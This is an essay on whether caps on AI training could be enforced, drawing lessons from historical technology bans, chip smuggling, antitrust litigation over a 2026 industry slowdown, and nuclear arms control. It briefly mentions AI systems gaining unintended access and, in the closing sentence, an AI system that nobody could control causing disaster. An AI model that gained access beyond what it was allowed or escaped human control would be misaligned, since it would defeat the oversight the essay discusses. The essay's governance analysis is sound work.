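Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors ignore any group of 100 chips or fewer. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, 100 chips will be enough in a little over six years, and if it falls sixtyfold a year, in about 20 months. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but they would then have to inspect many more sites, including smaller ones. This is why Barnett's plan restricts some research as well as chips.

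Using a model is also getting cheaper. That would make a dangerous model harder to control once it existed, although it does not change how much compute training takes.

### Smuggled chips and smuggled spinning machines

British exporters evaded the machinery ban by mislabeling machines and insuring the shipments against discovery. AI chips are also small and valuable, and smuggled ones may not appear in the sales and financial records that investigators use. Barnett is particularly concerned about smuggling, but he also warns about legal sales, because the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and chips held by many small buyers will be hard to collect later.

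A bigger difference is that AI chips are harder to copy than the machines Britain tried to keep from other countries. Those countries learned to build the machines themselves, but a buyer cannot take apart a smuggled AI chip and start making more in a workshop. Chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes, and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature.

This advantage depends on controlling chipmaking equipment as well. Britain's ban left a similar gap by exempting tools. Barnett recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into places likely to accept inspection later.

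One smuggled ribbon loom was enough to start Basel's industry, but a few dozen AI chips cannot currently train a leading model. A cap on training could therefore survive some smuggling as long as nobody gathers a large hidden stock of chips. It would be more vulnerable if developers learned to train a model across many small sites connected by the internet, and leading companies still publish research on doing so. Internet providers could look for the resulting traffic, though a competent developer might disguise it.

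Models are much easier to move than chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. The largest take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike the Philadelphia mechanic with his spinning mule, someone who downloads a model gets a working machine and needs only enough chips to run it. If a developer released a dangerous model this way, a later cap on training could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

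### Who would defend the limit

A limit on AI development would probably have weaker defenders than India's handloom reservation. A few companies would lose an enormous business opportunity, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower chance of disaster. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restrictions, as they already do against regulation.

Governments could reduce opposition to a limit by letting companies keep selling their existing models, much as staffing rules let railroads keep the fuel savings from diesel engines. But the companies and their investors are building data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving, so selling old models might not satisfy them. Society may also come to depend on AI so much that voters oppose a limit.

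More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier," which urged the American government to back an international system that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they turned to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone, even if all of them would be safer if everyone did.

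### A slowdown by agreement

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The exchange took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They said the companies had illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of earlier coordination, they also cited a July statement by senior employees about the pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

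The plaintiffs accepted that AI was dangerous but objected to companies setting limits through private agreements. Their lead lawyer said AI could "kill us all" if safety depended on such agreements among profit-making companies. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay, asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. The suit depends partly on whether executives who publicly endorse a rival's essay have made an agreement, and on whether their companies then delayed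 any releases.

Town law usually backed the guilds, and America's industrial codes of 1933 were exempt from antitrust law. The dockworkers' Rules on Containers had no such protection from shipping law, and a federal agency canceled them without weighing the jobs at stake. A court could likewise reject a safety agreement between AI companies without weighing its safety benefits, so the companies would face much less legal risk with an exemption from Congress.

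People calling for AI regulation are unlikely to get it soon. President Trump rejected their calls and called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy." On September 29, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access.

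The six companies that signed the accord accepted its first deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, then put minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary, and none limits how much compute a company may use or how capable its next model may be.

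### Rival states

An agreement among American companies would not bind their foreign competitors. Leiden banned the ribbon loom shortly before the whole Dutch Republic restricted it. Similarly, a state may accept a limit on AI only if it expects its rivals to do the same.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when two rival countries could keep an agreement to limit AI development. In the model, the country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests. Each country can monitor the other and respond if it detects cheating. They can sustain the agreement if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

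A pause becomes harder to sustain over time if both countries keep adding compute, because a country that secretly resumes development can reach the old frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last through month 18.9. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that an agreement would last longer if it also limited the growth of compute.

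Limits on AI would have one advantage over bans in the Holy Roman Empire, where power was divided among hundreds of princes and cities. The United States and China dominate AI development, so an agreement between them could cover most of it if each brought in its allies. Barnett warns that this could change if AI development spread to more countries or if the United States and China went to war.

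### How much restraint history allows

Matthijs Maas, who thinks people are too pessimistic about giving up technologies, has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In a Verfassungsblog essay, he reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and treaties ended Vietnam-era weather-control programs. Maas argues that people later assume such projects were never practical, even though some governments dropped them because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

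Some of the cases are better evidence than others. Maas says that American drivers preferred gasoline cars to electric ones partly because gasoline cars seemed more masculine, but weak batteries could explain the choice just as well. Some weapons may have been abandoned only because they were expensive or useless. Rick Korzekwa's group, AI Impacts, has tried to avoid this problem by looking for cases in which people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) discusses the group's studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

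Maas doubts that the history provides a reliable plan for limiting AI. Restraint was easier when a project would take a long time and earn nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He found these conditions weaker or absent for AI. Companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, which makes AI more like the ribbon loom than the nuclear-powered aircraft.

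In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can replace most human labor would cause "explosive growth," which they define as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent this.

One of their reasons is that if AI could multiply output many times over, governments would have a strong incentive to allow it, and anyone who evaded a limit could profit enormously. Under Desmet and Parente's theory, only an extremely costly fight could stop a technology that profitable. The other reason is that training will get cheaper. The human brain learns with very little energy and data, so they see no reason AI should always need giant data centers. Enforcing a cap might eventually require surveillance of a kind no state has attempted.

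Their historical evidence is thinner. They rely mainly on Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on skilled workers emigrating, which they say did not meaningfully slow the spread of industrial technology. But the bans did raise foreign manufacturers' costs. Britain was also trying to keep to itself a profitable technology that other countries wanted. A limit that several powers wanted for their own safety would face less resistance.

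Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back growth for several decades, but they accept that regulation could delay AI's economic effects. They also thought limits on the largest training runs would be enforceable for some time because of the runs' size. A government that wanted five years to study the risks could accept most of their argument.

Barnett agrees that cheaper training would eventually defeat a cap, but concludes that governments should prepare now. He sorts the dangers by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspection can change its mind, and a company's political influence can decline, but a more efficient training method or a dangerous model is almost impossible to take back once released. He therefore recommends tracking chips, discouraging direct sales to small buyers, keeping chipmaking concentrated and requiring companies to report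 what their models can do.

The weakest part of his case is the timing. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model would be too capable, so he cannot say how long the opportunity will last. He infers that governments should act early, which follows if the preparations are as cheap as he believes. But concentrating chips in a few large companies' data centers would also give those companies more power.

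### Saving jobs and preventing a catastrophe

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that the bans had a different purpose. Weavers wanted to protect their income from a machine that made ribbons cheaper for everybody else, whereas a limit on dangerous AI would protect the buyers too. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* attributes the Luddites' defeat to the fact that far more people gained from the machines than lost, and the winners were willing to ignore the losers. If the danger is a catastrophe, there is no such majority of winners, and even the machine's owners have a reason to support the limit.

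Limits meant to protect lives should win more political support than bans meant to protect jobs, provided that people believe in the danger. The difference in purpose probably helps less with enforcement. A customs officer who can't tell a forbidden machine from a legal one will miss it whatever the reason for the ban, and cheaper training will weaken a cap whether legislators meant to protect jobs or lives. Failure could also do more harm. The imperial ribbon ban helped some guild weavers even though thousands of forbidden looms were running in Basel, but a single illegal model could cause the catastrophe that a limit was meant to prevent.

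Many researchers therefore prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A limit that froze an American lead in AI could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

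The nuclear case also offers a precedent for inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet under the START treaties they agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, states could make AI agreements about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

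But chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Anyone can copy a published AI model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it for many ordinary purposes. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risk of AI. Hatz thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is still useful because the differences can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

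Erdil and Besiroglu use the same history to predict that control of AI will be imperfect. They expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, more than nuclear energy, which regulators could restrict because it promised less profit and no military advantage. By Maas's count, however, most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons stopped. Both descriptions are accurate, and how reassuring they are about AI depends on how many countries would have to build a dangerous system before it caused a disaster. The world has so far survived several countries having nuclear weapons, but a single AI system that nobody could control might be enough to cause a disaster.
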